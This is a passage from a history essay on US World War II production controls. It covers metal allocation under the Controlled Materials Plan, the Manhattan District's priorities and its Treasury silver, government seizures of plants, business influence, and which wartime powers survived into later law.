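According to the history, the contractors and scientists were also to blame, because they knew they were working on the country's top project and expected to be given whatever they needed. The District's priority therefore gave them less reason to plan ahead, much as a cost-plus contract gave them less reason to economize. A contractor who ordered a valve late did not bear the loss when a gasoline plant had to wait for its own valves as a result.

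Under Secretary Patterson gave Nelson a more reassuring account in January 1944, writing that the District's needs had not been large enough to interfere seriously with other important programs. But he was asking Nelson to reaffirm the project's priority over all others, so he had reason to play down the interference. He also wrote before the worst conflicts, which came later that year when the District took over Thordarson's schedule, reserved most of Duriron's machining capacity and obtained the transfer of the Allis-Chalmers machinists.

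The District made some effort to limit the damage. It told its officers to order earlier, looked for more suppliers, and standardized parts so that factories had fewer different items to make. It also obtained equipment and workers to expand some factories, and other programs benefited from the extra capacity.

It is impossible to say how much the other programs lost, because the District's history gives no total, although officers had to estimate the delays when they asked for higher ratings. The small value of the AAA orders suggests that the effect on war production as a whole was modest. Particular factories could still have had serious delays, since a few thousand dollars' worth of valves could hold up a plant worth millions. The District had asked for AAA because it needed such parts itself.

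## Allocating steel, copper and aluminum

The Manhattan District's high priority ratings moved its orders ahead of others but did not increase the supply of metal. A priority sets which customer a supplier serves first, and an allocation sets how much each customer may have. Suppose a steel mill can roll 100 tons in a quarter and two shipyards each order 80. If one yard has the higher priority, it gets its 80 tons and the other gets 20. If the government allocates the steel instead, it might give the yards 50 tons each, and each would know before the quarter began how many hulls it could start.

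Priorities work well enough when orders roughly match supply, but in 1942 orders exceeded supply. According to *Full Tide of War*, another part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history, the WPB found in January that the year's war programs totaled about $60 billion, while the country could produce perhaps $40 billion. Industry beat that estimate by 10 percent, which still left a large gap. By October the programs for 1943 had reached $115 billion, far beyond what the WPB's planners thought possible.

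Ratings could not close this gap. According to a January 1943 U.S. Naval Institute article, a rating did not set an amount, so a purchasing officer could put the same rating on an order for 10 tons or 10,000. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

### Why the Production Requirements Plan failed

At first, officials asked metal producers what orders they held, then told them which to fill. But a producer rarely knew what its metal was for. The Army and Navy Munitions Board examined one order for raw material and found that it was the 64th subcontract in its chain. Even when officials could trace aluminum to a destroyer, they could not tell whether it would go into gun-aiming equipment or a decorative fitting. They might also approve aluminum for a motor but refuse the copper for its wiring, which wasted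 the aluminum.

The Production Requirements Plan, nicknamed "Purp", began as a voluntary program in November 1941. According to Time's *Last Chance for Purp*, the trial failed, and in the summer of 1942 Nelson ordered all 25,000 war contractors to take part. Every quarter each firm, whether it built tanks or made screws for them, reported what metal it held and what it expected to need. The WPB then told the firm how much it could buy and which ratings it could use.

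The plan had some advantages. The reports covered about 95 percent of war industry's needs for basic materials and helped officials spot hoarding. The plan also took away prime contractors' power to rate raw-material orders as they pleased, which had been one cause of inflated ratings.

But many of the reports came in late. Firms had to file for the first quarter of 1943 by October 25, 1942, and by October 31 the WPB had not received reports from 11,500 of the 30,000 plants it expected to file, according to *Victory* (1942), the official weekly bulletin of the Office of War Information. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, cite a 1949 study that blamed the plan's troubles on opposition inside the WPB and on a staff that was too small and had too little time to organize.

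The main problem was that the reports did not show which finished weapons a firm's metal went into, and a larger staff would not have solved it. Suppose the WPB had enough metal for only 50 of the 100 tanks the Army wanted. It would have had to find every firm that made parts for those tanks and cut each firm's metal for those parts by half. If it gave the engine maker enough for 100 engines and the turret maker enough for 50 turrets, the Army would get 50 tanks and 50 engines it could not use. Some manufacturers did not know that they were making weapons parts. The WPB tried to have firms put an end-use code on every purchase order, but it dropped the requirement in November 1942 after several months.

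### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, moved from the Army and Navy Munitions Board to the WPB in September 1942. His Controlled Materials Plan based allocations of steel, copper and aluminum on the finished weapon instead of the individual firm. The WPB announced the plan on November 2, 1942. It took partial effect on April 1, 1943, and full effect on July 1.

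The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminum. Most weapons needed at least one of them, so an agency that received less metal had to cut its programs and would then order fewer tires, valves and machine tools too. Firms continued to use ratings to buy everything else.

A prime contractor began by drawing up a bill of materials, a list of the metal needed to make one unit of its product, including the parts its subcontractors made. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan General Instructions on Bills of Materials* (1942) told contractors to include the metal they would lose as scrap. If a finished part weighed 20 pounds and the machinist cut away 5 pounds to make it, the bill had to show 25. The contractor might also have to give a lead time, the number of months between the mill's delivery of the metal and the completion of the product. Officials needed the lead time to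 work out which quarter's steel would go into a tank due in December.

The contractor sent the bill of materials to a claimant agency, the government body that requested metal on its behalf. There were seven claimant agencies at first, including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission and the Office of Civilian Supply, and fourteen by August 1943. Each agency multiplied the metal needed for one unit by the number of units it wanted and claimed the total for the quarter. The first claims, for April to June 1943, were due on January 1, along with estimates extending into the first half of 1944.

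The WPB's Requirements Committee then compared the claims with the expected supply. Every claimant agency had a representative on the committee, but its chairman, Eberstadt, made the decisions, and the armed services could appeal to Nelson. Each agency received an allotment, a stated quantity of each metal for the quarter, and had to adjust its programs to fit. Agencies could also promise contractors metal for later quarters so that they could plan ahead. These promises were limited to 80 percent of the current amount for the next quarter, 60 percent for the one after that and 40 percent for any later quarter.

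Next, the agency divided its allotment among its prime contractors and gave each an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. A contractor kept the metal it needed for its own work and passed the rest, with the number, to its subcontractors, who did the same with their suppliers. Mills filled orders that carried these numbers, although firms could buy small amounts from warehouses without a number. Each month the WPB told most mills what shapes and quantities to produce, and a mill had to refuse orders beyond the capacity the WPB had set. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

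This chain suited tanks and ships, which a contractor made for one agency, but not ball bearings, because a bearing maker sold to many customers and could not sensibly collect a few pounds of steel from each. The WPB listed such goods as Class B products, and its industry branches gave their makers metal directly, much as the Production Requirements Plan had done. The WPB's *Controlled Materials Plan Official CMP Class B Product List* (1942) included electric motors, bicycles, lawn mowers and glue pots. Any other product made from the three metals was Class A, and its maker got metal through the chain of contracts.

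### One quarter in small numbers

Suppose the mills can supply 1,000 tons of steel next quarter and four agencies claim 1,250 tons.

| Claimant agency | Claim (tons) | Allotment (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| War Department | 450 | 380 |
| Navy Department | 330 | 290 |
| Maritime Commission | 220 | 190 |
| Office of Civilian Supply | 250 | 140 |
| Total | 1,250 | 1,000 |

The committee can cut agencies by different proportions instead of taking a fifth from each. Here it takes 70 tons from the War Department, perhaps because some of the guns would sit in storage, and 110 tons from the Office of Civilian Supply.

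The War Department's claim included 120 tons for 60 gun carriages, at 2 tons each. After the cut, it decides to build 50 and allots the contractor 100 tons. The contractor uses 1.2 tons of steel per carriage itself, so it keeps 60 tons and passes 40 tons to the firm that makes the frames. That firm uses 0.6 tons per carriage, so it keeps 30 tons and passes 10 tons to a forge that makes the axles. Each firm orders steel with the allotment number it received, and the three firms' orders add up to 100 tons.

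The wheel bearings are a Class B product, so their steel is not part of the 100 tons. The bearing maker applies to its industry branch at the WPB. Under the original plan, the branch drew its metal from the Office of Civilian Supply, so that office's 140 tons had to cover gun parts as well as civilian goods.

With ratings alone, the contractor would have ordered steel for 60 carriages, and the mills would have had 250 tons of orders they could not fill. Nobody would have known in advance which ones. The frame maker might have finished 60 frames while the forge got enough steel for only 45 axles. With allotments, all three firms know before they start that they are making parts for 50 carriages.

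Agencies had reason to exaggerate their needs, which made the committee's task harder. An agency that needed 400 tons and expected to lose a fifth of its claim could protect itself by asking for 500. For the last quarter of 1943, agencies claimed 19.6 million tons of carbon steel against an estimated supply of 15.4 million, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff.

The committee allotted 16.7 million tons, more than the mills were expected to make. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) explains that the committee did this on purpose, because some of every allotment went unused when a program changed or a factory ran short of workers. The agencies passed only 15.9 million tons to their contractors.

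Small users created most of the paperwork. In late 1943, 15 percent of the applications for steel accounted for 90 percent of the tonnage. The WPB simplified the rules in 1944 and cut the number of applications from 210,000 to 120,000 a year.

### Limitation and conservation orders

The WPB could also reduce the demand for metal by issuing two kinds of orders. A limitation order restricted or stopped the manufacture of a product, such as refrigerators. A conservation order restricted the use of a material, such as aluminum in refrigerator trays.

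The end of civilian car production in February 1942 shows how much a limitation order could achieve. Gropman notes that the car industry had been using 80 percent of the country's rubber, 34 percent of its lead, 13 percent of its copper and about 10 percent of its aluminum. The order let the government decide what the car companies used their metal for, but it did not save all of these materials, because the same companies soon needed metal for tanks and aircraft engines.

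Conservation orders could be very detailed. In November 1942 a revised order barred stainless steel from more than 75 products, including coffee pots and farm machinery. It also added about 100 items, such as lunch boxes, hair curlers and sewing thimbles, to the list of goods that manufacturers could not make from any iron or steel. Manufacturers had 30 days to use up part of their stocks. That month the head of the WPB's Office of Civilian Supply said that cars, refrigerators, radios, housing and similar goods would get only 1.5 percent of the steel and less than 1 percent of the copper.

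By May 1942 Nelson had stopped production of more than 400 civilian products that used iron and steel. International Silver, which made tableware, switched to surgical instruments, shells and gasoline bombs. Many small firms could not switch, and some went bankrupt because they could not get materials.

### The Manhattan District and the Treasury's silver

The Manhattan District was part of the Army, so its metal came out of the War Department's share. The bomb project was badly suited to a system that required accurate forecasts. The first claims were due on January 1, 1943, before DuPont had decided how to cool the Hanford reactors, and nobody could draw up a reliable bill of materials for a reactor without knowing the cooling method.

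The District's forecasts were therefore unreliable, and it needed emergency allotments when they turned out too low. Its power to issue AAA ratings helped little, because ratings no longer determined who received the three controlled metals. The District could use a rating to speed up delivery of a pump, but the pump's maker still needed an allotment of steel.

Before the plan existed, the project had avoided one large claim on copper by using silver instead. The magnets at Y-12 needed thousands of tons of metal for their coils, and copper was scarce in 1942 because the services needed it for ammunition and electrical equipment. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, and the Treasury had a great deal of it in storage. The Army borrowed about 14,700 tons, worth roughly $300 million at the Treasury's buying price. Contractors made it into strips, which Allis-Chalmers wound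 into coils. The government kept title to the silver, as it did to the plant, and the last of the silver went back to the Treasury in 1970.

Copper coils with the same electrical resistance would have weighed about 13,300 tons, less than the silver ones because copper is less dense. That was less than 1 percent of the 1.75 million tons of copper that officials expected to have in 1942, so the country could have found enough. But nearly all the copper was going to orders with high ratings, so the District would have had to take it from other war programs. The silver was sitting in vaults, so lending it took almost nothing from those programs.

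### Whether the plan won the production battle

Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the success of American war production. The most influential was Eliot Janeway, who wrote in 1951 that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He pointed out that munitions output almost doubled between 1942, before the plan had taken effect, and 1943, after it had. The Army's official history compared the plan's launch to D-Day. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to explain the increase, though Rockoff had accepted the usual view in his own 1984 book.

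They reprint the WPB's own estimates of munitions output, along with the economist John Kendrick's figures for national security spending.

| Year | Munitions output (billions of dollars, 1943 costs) | Multiple of previous year | National security spending as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | – | 2.2% |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 9.3% |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 3.7 | 29.8% |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 1.8 | 42.1% |
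| 1944 | 61.3 | 1.1 | 44.7% |

Output grew fastest in 1942, before the plan. The increase in annual output from 1942 to 1943 also partly reflects growth during 1942. Suppose a factory makes 1 tank in January 1942, 2 in February and so on up to 12 in December, then 12 a month throughout 1943. It makes 78 tanks in 1942 and 144 in 1943, an increase of 85 percent, although its monthly output did not grow during 1943.

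Real output kept growing in early 1943, but monthly figures show that most of the growth came before the plan became compulsory. In July 1943 munitions production was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak. The economist Simon Kuznets, allowing for the inefficiency of new war factories, separately estimated that war output rose only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested when the trend in output changed. Total munitions production began to grow much faster in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and stopped growing after December 1943. Of the seven categories they examined, only ammunition had its growth speed up between those dates, in February 1943, two months before the plan took partial effect. Growth in total production did not speed up when the plan began.

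Another, weaker test compared monthly growth before and after the plan, allowing for the number of unemployed workers still available. Growth was 1.16 percentage points higher with the plan, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error was wide, and the true effect could have been anywhere from a loss of more than 4 points a month to a gain of more than 6. The data therefore cannot rule out a useful effect in the few months between the plan's start and the peak of production.

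### Whether metal was still scarce

The plan could have raised output only if a shortage of metal was still limiting it. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October 1943 and steel in March 1944. Landon-Lane and Rockoff say production then fell because customers ordered less. They add that firms would not have left so many allotments unused if metal had been very scarce.

Nelson, who dismissed Eberstadt in February 1943 before the plan took effect, later wrote that manufacturers already had their contracts and were looking for materials by the time the requests came in. The two men had been rivals, but the low value of many allotments supports Nelson's account.

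According to the WPB's report for 1944, flat steel was so scarce early in the year that the WPB set special quotas for steel plate, but in the second quarter it could meet all military claims in full. Supply fell in the third quarter because the armed services had drafted workers from the metal industries, which does not fit the claim that falling orders alone reduced production. Ammunition programs grew sharply in the fall, and in December the WPB used the plan to hold back civilian production. The WPB had an interest in defending its system, but the episode suggests the plan was useful when demand changed suddenly, even if it did not create the growth of 1942.

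Shipbuilding and aircraft production are useful tests of the plan because both used large amounts of controlled metal. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of labor rose about 12 percent between July 1943 and its peak a few months later. The plan added at most that much, and probably much less, because shipyards were also getting faster by building the same ships repeatedly.

The office that divided certain aluminum shapes among aircraft manufacturers overstated its needs. When it received less than it requested, it did not cut aircraft schedules as the plan required. The office took two quarters to bring its stated needs into line with actual production, and by then aircraft output was only two months from its peak.

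### What the timing argument leaves out

The timing is strong evidence against Janeway's claim, but it concerns only one part of wartime planning. The Army cut its 1942 supply program from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, partly because of pressure from the WPB. Limitation orders had already moved car factories out of civilian production. If these measures helped output, they would have done so in 1942 and early 1943, before the plan took effect.

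Landon-Lane and Rockoff see the Controlled Materials Plan as a retreat from central control. The earlier Production Requirements Plan covered a much longer list of materials and had the WPB decide how much each firm could buy. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, the WPB set each agency's share and left most other decisions to the agencies and their contractors. This is a fair account of how the work was divided, but the new plan also limited each program more strictly, because an agency could no longer order more steel than its share and hope that a high priority rating would get it delivered.

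They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush, because the government offered good prices for munitions and companies and workers rushed to supply them. They calculate that corporate profits after tax rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942, measured in 1939 prices. That increase of nearly half is well below the doubling that Gropman reports for the height of the war, but it was still a strong incentive. Critics had accused the aluminum company Alcoa of expanding too slowly before the war. It began building new plants when the Defense Plant Corporation offered contracts with good profits and little risk, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943.

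The comparison explains why companies wanted the work. They also needed time to build factories and train workers, whatever system the government used. But the comparison does not explain how they shared scarce metal. In an ordinary boom, the price of steel would rise until some buyers gave up. The government held prices down during the war, so someone had to decide which buyers would go without. The government was also the main customer and paid for many of the new factories, which gave it a great deal of control over what companies produced.

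## Legal compulsion and the influence of business

Most companies took war work because it paid, but the government could also force them. A company that refused to fill a military order could lose control of its plant, and workers who went on strike could lose the draft deferments that let them stay in civilian jobs instead of joining the Army. The government used these powers far less often than it used contracts, and companies had considerable power over the terms of their work.

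### The law behind the contracts

Section 9 of the *Selective Training and Service Act* (U.S. Congress, 1940), the law that created the wartime draft, let the President, through the War or Navy Department, place a compulsory order for a product with any company that usually made it or was capable of making it. The company had to fill that order ahead of all others, at a price the department considered reasonable. If it refused, the President could seize the plant in return for fair compensation, and the people responsible faced up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Compulsory orders went further than priority ratings, which could not force a company into a new line of business.

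The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 made it a crime to deliberately break WPB orders, with the same penalties as for cheating under the Controlled Materials Plan. It also let the military petition a court to take land, buildings and the equipment inside them, and move in as soon as it had filed. For most companies, the WPB's power to cut off their metal was probably the greater threat, because the agency could use it without a trial.

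Section 9 dealt with companies that refused orders and did not mention strikes. When Roosevelt seized Air Associates, an aircraft parts maker, during a labor dispute in October 1941, he cited only his general powers as President and Commander in Chief. Congress closed this gap in June 1943, after a series of coal strikes, by passing the War Labor Disputes Act (also called the Smith-Connally Act) over Roosevelt's veto. The Act let the President seize a plant if he found that a labor dispute had interrupted its work and would unduly delay the war effort. He had to return the plant within 60 days after it regained its earlier efficiency (U.S. Congress, 1943). The Act also made it a crime to organize a strike in a seized plant.

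A threatened strike could be enough for the government to seize a company. Roosevelt's order to seize a Kentucky radio tube maker cited only a "threatened interruption" of its work. The company challenged the order in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp. v. Badeau* (U.S. District Court, 1944).

### How often the government seized plants

During the war, the government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times (Waxman and Weitzman 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*). That is about one seizure for every 500 of the 25,000 war contractors that Nelson ordered into the Production Requirements Plan. The ratio is rough because some seizures covered many companies at once, such as the takeover of the coal mines in May 1943.

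The Army carried out about half of all the seizures. The Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959), counts 25 between November 1943 and July 1945. The War Department asked for 11 of these, agreed to 4 and objected to the other 10. None of the cases the history describes in detail began because a company had refused a military contract.

There were exceptions elsewhere. In April 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical because it was producing too few aircraft. Brewster's Long Island plant later supplied machine tools for Los Alamos. Duncan's (2017) review of *Destructive Creation*, the historian Mark Wilson's 2016 book on the war economy, also mentions seizures for poor performance.

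Seizure usually left the managers in place. In his order for the International Nickel plants, Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let management keep its functions "to the maximum degree possible". Keeping the managers was easy when the workers were resisting, because the owners wanted production to resume, but much harder when the owners were defying the government.

### North American Aviation and Air Associates

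In June 1941 workers at North American Aviation in Inglewood, California, went on strike, defying a mediation agreement. Some officials believed Communists were behind the strike. Attorney General Robert Jackson said it was closer to an insurrection, according to the newspaper report *Army Takes Over Plant*. Roosevelt sent in the Army, and the officer in command soon telegraphed that employees were "streaming in". Production resumed within three days, and the Army returned the plant after three weeks. The company briefly lost some control, but the government had used its power against the strikers.

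Air Associates, in New Jersey, was a harder case because its managers caused the trouble. They kept challenging the union's right to represent the workers and rejected the recommendations of federal mediators. The Army Air Forces threatened to cancel the company's contracts, then found they could not quickly place the orders elsewhere. Time reported that 2,100 soldiers with machine guns and fixed bayonets took possession of the factory.

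Under pressure from the War Department, the directors reluctantly replaced the management. The Army and Navy advanced the company money, and its main banks gave it better terms. In December 1941 the company signed a contract with the union, and the Army left. Within three months production had fallen behind again, and it improved only after the old managers regained control in April 1942. The government could remove the managers, but it had not found anyone who could run the plant as well.

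### S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward

S. A. Woods, a Boston machinery company, made shells for the Army. In August 1942 the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, ordered it to accept three union demands. One was maintenance of membership, which required union members to stay in the union while the contract lasted. The company refused, and Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over even though the shell plant was in full production. Under Secretary Patterson argued that no company or union could be allowed to defy the board.

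The president and vice president of Woods held a controlling interest, so the Army could not get the directors to replace them. Instead, it hired the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, to run the plants. Murray operated them until the end of August 1945, more than two years after Congress set its 60-day limit. By then the Army could get its shells more cheaply elsewhere, but it kept ordering them from Woods. Murray was reluctant to keep making woodworking machines without the shell contracts, and officials feared that closing the plant would weaken the government's labor policy.

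Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company with 78,000 employees, had even less to do with weapons. But it had told the WPB that it was essential to the war effort, and had received tens of thousands of priority ratings. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a contract with the union at its Chicago warehouse, and the workers struck in April 1944. Secretary Stimson objected to using soldiers to run a store, so Roosevelt gave the job to the Secretary of Commerce. When Avery refused to leave his office, two soldiers carried him out.

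The government left within two weeks. A Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake, and Avery had continued to manage most of the company by telephone. After another strike in December, Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over operations in nine cities. The Army seized the company's records and dismissed store managers. The government sued the company and 16 of its officers to establish that the seizure was legal (*United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, U.S. District Court, 1945). It lost, then won on appeal in June 1945.

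By the time the Army withdrew in October, it had put most of the union's demands into effect. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case because the dispute was over. It did not rule on a President's power to seize a company without Congress's permission until the 1952 steel case.

Woods and Montgomery Ward show that the government was willing to seize companies to protect the authority of its labor board. When soldiers took over tanneries in Salem, Massachusetts, in November 1943, an Army labor official wrote that the real reason was to enforce the ban on strikes, and that the government did not care about the tanneries' production as such.

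The number of seizures is therefore a poor measure of how far the government forced companies to make weapons. It also does not prove that companies acted freely, since one might have signed a contract because it knew about section 9. But fear of seizure seems to have played little part in DuPont's decision to build the plutonium plants.

### Draft deferments

The government could also use the draft to pressure individual workers. General Lewis Hershey, who ran the draft, told local boards in June 1941 to cancel the deferments of workers whose strikes held up defense production. Los Angeles boards had already begun doing this to strikers at North American Aviation. In 1944 the threat of immediate induction helped end a strike by Philadelphia transit workers. The Army referred four of the leaders to the draft authorities, who ordered two to report for induction.

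Workers became scarcer in 1943, though *Mobilizing Labor*, another chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's history, notes that acute shortages of industrial workers were limited to a few areas. That January, the government told draft boards to give more weight to a man's job than to whether he had a family to support. The boards disliked drafting fathers and largely ignored the instruction. In December, Congress stopped the draft from selecting men by occupation.

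A year later James Byrnes, the head of the Office of War Mobilization, tried again. He ordered draft boards to induct men under 38 who left essential jobs without permission or did not work in essential industries. They inducted more than 12,000, few of them fit for military service. The Army never carried out its plan to send them back to war industry, because they had little reason to accept factory work they had already refused. According to the Army history, the program accomplished very little.

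These measures fell mainly on workers. Employers such as Duriron often benefited, because a deferment tied to a job gave a skilled machinist a strong reason to stay. The government could also have put pressure on a company by refusing to defer its skilled staff, but the cases in the Army history involve strikers and men who changed jobs.

### Bargaining before Pearl Harbor

Companies had the most power to refuse in 1940 and 1941, when the country was at peace and civilian customers were buying again. In June 1940 Henry Ford rejected a plan to build Rolls-Royce aircraft engines because most of them would go to Britain. Packard, a smaller car company, took the order instead.

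Aircraft makers hesitated over the financial terms. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the industry still built its planes largely by hand in 1940. The government was asking it to build large factories for orders that might stop within a few years. Congress had also just lowered the maximum profit on military aircraft and warships to 8 percent. Many companies waited for Congress to change the tax and profit rules before committing. In October 1940 Congress suspended the profit limit and approved the five-year tax write-off for war plants, along with a new tax on excess profits.

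Stimson accepted that a capitalist country had to "let business make money out of the process or business won't work" (quoted by Gropman, from the historian Robert Cuff). Companies had some reason to be cautious about investing in war plants, because a factory built for bombers might be worth little in peacetime. The government could spare them that risk by paying for the plants itself, as it did through the Defense Plant Corporation.

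The car companies had less excuse for delay, since they already had factories and workers. They made about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941, roughly 900,000 more than in 1939, using metal and rubber that the armed services would soon need. The OPM, whose director general came from General Motors, cut their output only gradually. Section 9 let the government place compulsory orders with them, but Roosevelt did not stop their civilian production until the country was at war.

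### Executives in government

Industrialists had advised the government on mobilization from the beginning. In August 1939 Roosevelt appointed a War Resources Board of businessmen under Edward Stettinius of United States Steel. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, the board told him that the country did not need more capacity to make steel or aluminum. The board was wrong about aluminum, which was scarce within two years. Labor, farmers and liberals complained that the board did not represent them, and Roosevelt dissolved it in November.

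The OPM and the WPB then hired several hundred executives for a dollar a year each, while their companies kept paying their salaries. These "dollar-a-year men" ran many of the WPB's industry branches, which decided what each industry could make and how much material it received. One reason for hiring them was that few people outside an industry knew which of its factories could switch to war work. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also found in Eberstadt's papers that it was very hard to recruit people with experience of controlling materials to work full time in Washington.

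*Converting Industry*, a government booklet on the change to war production, lists Philip Reed, the chairman of General Electric, as chief of the bureau that supervised the industry branches. James Knowlson, who ran the WPB's industry operations, came from Stewart-Warner, a maker of car instruments.

Nelson did not let these men rule on their own companies' affairs, but this was only a partial safeguard. An executive on loan from a refrigerator company could not give it extra steel, but he could still argue for delaying an order that would stop all refrigerator production. Robert Guthrie, who ran the textile branch, resigned in March 1942 and accused executives on Nelson's staff of slowing the change to war production. The WPB did act against a powerful industry when it banned civilian car production, but only after Pearl Harbor.

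### Antitrust immunity

War production also required competitors to cooperate. Suppose two bearing makers agreed that each would make half the sizes, so that neither had to keep resetting its machines. Output would rise, but in peacetime the Justice Department could prosecute them for dividing the market.

In April 1941 Jackson told the OPM that the Justice Department would not prosecute companies for joint action that the agency had requested and its lawyers had approved. In March 1942 the department agreed to postpone antitrust cases that the Army or Navy believed would interfere with war production. A law passed that June gave companies full immunity for any joint action that the WPB's chairman certified as necessary to the war.

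General Electric was among the companies that benefited from the postponements. Prosecutors had accused it of conspiring with the German firm Krupp to control the price of tungsten carbide, a very hard material used in cutting tools. The case did not go to trial until 1947, and the court convicted the company the following year. In the meantime, the companies kept any advantage they had gained and their executives could concentrate on production, though they could still face punishment later.

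### Who received the contracts

In 1946 the Smaller War Plants Corporation, a federal agency set up to help small manufacturers, reported to the Senate on $175 billion of prime contracts awarded between June 1940 and September 1944. About 18,500 companies received contracts, but the 100 largest recipients received 67 percent of the total value, and General Motors alone received about 8 percent. The top 100 averaged about $1.2 billion each and the rest about $3 million.

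Prime contracts overstate the concentration, because large companies subcontracted some of the work. The agency found that they subcontracted about a third of it by value, but that roughly three quarters of that third went to other companies with more than 500 employees. Small firms therefore received only about 8 percent of the value of the large companies' contracts. Small subcontractors also depended on larger companies for their allotments of metal under the Controlled Materials Plan.

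Military officers had reasons to prefer big companies. One contract with General Motors took less time to arrange than a hundred with machine shops, and Duncan notes that conversion was expensive for middle-sized firms. Small companies were angry about this preference by the spring of 1942. It probably saved time in the first year of the war, when the armed services had few people to supervise contracts, but it gave the largest companies new equipment and experience that their smaller competitors lacked.

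### The Truman Committee

The Senate set up a special committee under Harry Truman in March 1941 to investigate the defense program. In June it blamed the aluminum shortage on both Alcoa, almost the only producer, and the OPM, which had accepted the company's assurances that supplies would be sufficient. In August it reported that the Army had wasted money on training camps through poor planning and contracts that gave builders little reason to keep costs down.

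In January 1942 the Truman Committee criticized the dollar-a-year system, under which executives worked for the government while their companies still paid their salaries. It argued that even an honest executive in this position would tend to see problems as his industry saw them, and it wanted the government to end the practice. Nelson told the senators that he could not replace these men quickly and that many could not afford to live on government pay. Truman still disliked the system but let Nelson keep it.

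The committee also found problems with the quality of large companies' work. In 1943 it found that Carnegie-Illinois Steel, a subsidiary of United States Steel, had falsified tests on steel plate, some of it intended for ships. That year it also reported that an Ohio plant owned by Curtiss-Wright, which held more war contracts by value than any company except General Motors, had sold the Army defective aircraft engines with help from some of the Army's own inspectors.

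Truman's committee could not check every program. In June 1943 Truman agreed to Stimson's request to leave the plutonium project alone, so the committee did not examine DuPont's work at Hanford during the war.

### Who controlled whom

Wilson argues that the government dominated the relationship. According to UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017), he describes how industry responded to heavy wartime regulation with a publicity campaign that praised its own contribution and dismissed the government's. In 1942, for example, the National Association of Manufacturers toured the country to promote production for victory. Jaworski (2017), reviewing *Destructive Creation*, emphasizes Wilson's evidence that the number of inspectors and auditors grew during the war and that companies complained about paperwork. Wilson calls business and government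 "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners".

The seizures, the renegotiation of profits and the government's payments for new factories are good evidence for this reading. Public money paid for roughly two thirds of the wartime expansion in industrial plant. But Duncan doubts that Wilson has settled the question. He notes that businessmen headed many government agencies, that large companies dominated prime contracting, and that General Motors and DuPont used loopholes to reduce their taxes. Companies' complaints about regulation also do not show who had more power, since a company could resent its auditors and still profit greatly from the war.

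Paul Koistinen argues in *Arsenal of World War II* (2004) that large companies and the military shared control at the expense of labor, small business and reformers. The contract figures and the industry branches support this view. Nelson's decision to give the armed services much of his power over priorities does too, because it left buying to officers who preferred to deal with large firms.

The dispute over returning to civilian production is a harder test of Koistinen's argument. In 1944 Nelson wanted to let factories in areas with idle workers start making civilian goods. The War Department objected that this would draw workers away from war plants, and in December the WPB suspended the plan for 90 days wherever labor was critically short. The Army had overridden businesses that wanted to return to their old markets. But the delay could also help large companies still busy with military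 orders, by keeping smaller competitors from returning to civilian customers first. The episode is compatible with shared control, although the Army's fear of a labor shortage is enough to explain its position.

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives most of the credit to business, especially to Knudsen and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser. Herman is right that officials could not have designed and run the plants without companies' skills, as with Hanford's extra tubes. But he also credits the government's Controlled Materials Plan with matching metal to military orders. The size of American output is weak evidence that private enterprise was the decisive advantage. Gropman points out that the United States had plentiful raw materials, a large workforce and factories that no enemy could bomb, and that Germany, once it prepared for a long war, increased its productivity by more than the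 United States did.

Much of the disagreement depends on which years a historian emphasizes. In 1940 a car or aircraft company could wait for better terms because it had other customers and the government badly needed its factories. After February 1942 the car companies could no longer sell new cars to the public, and from April the government could take back excessive profits. Companies still had influence through their executives in Washington and skills that only they had, but most large manufacturers could no longer refuse war work and continue their ordinary business.

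## Which wartime powers survived into present law

Most wartime controls ended within two years of Japan's surrender. The Controlled Materials Plan stopped on September 30, 1945, and the WPB closed in November, leaving a smaller agency to ration building materials and a few other goods. The WPB's priority powers were nearly gone by spring 1947. The War Labor Disputes Act, the basis for many wartime seizures, expired that June.

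### The atomic monopoly

Congress treated the bomb project differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly enriched uranium and plutonium, and of nearly every plant that could make it. The act also ended private patents on inventions useful only for making the material or for atomic weapons, and provided compensation for patents it canceled. The Manhattan District had bargained over patents contract by contract, but after 1946 the government no longer had to bargain for the most sensitive ones.

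Private companies still ran the plants. The act let the new Atomic Energy Commission hire them to make the material in government-owned plants, so Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge and General Electric at Hanford. The Department of Energy, which later inherited the plants, still hires private operators. Los Alamos, for example, is run by a company owned jointly by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research organization Battelle. That company won the contract in a 2018 competition and replaced an earlier group of operators, but most of the staff and all of the buildings stayed.

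Congress later relaxed the monopoly on civilian uses, allowing companies to own licensed reactors from 1954 and the fuel from 1964. The original monopoly had been easy to impose because the government already owned the only large plants that made the material, and no company lost a business when Congress passed the act.

### Title I: ratings and allocations

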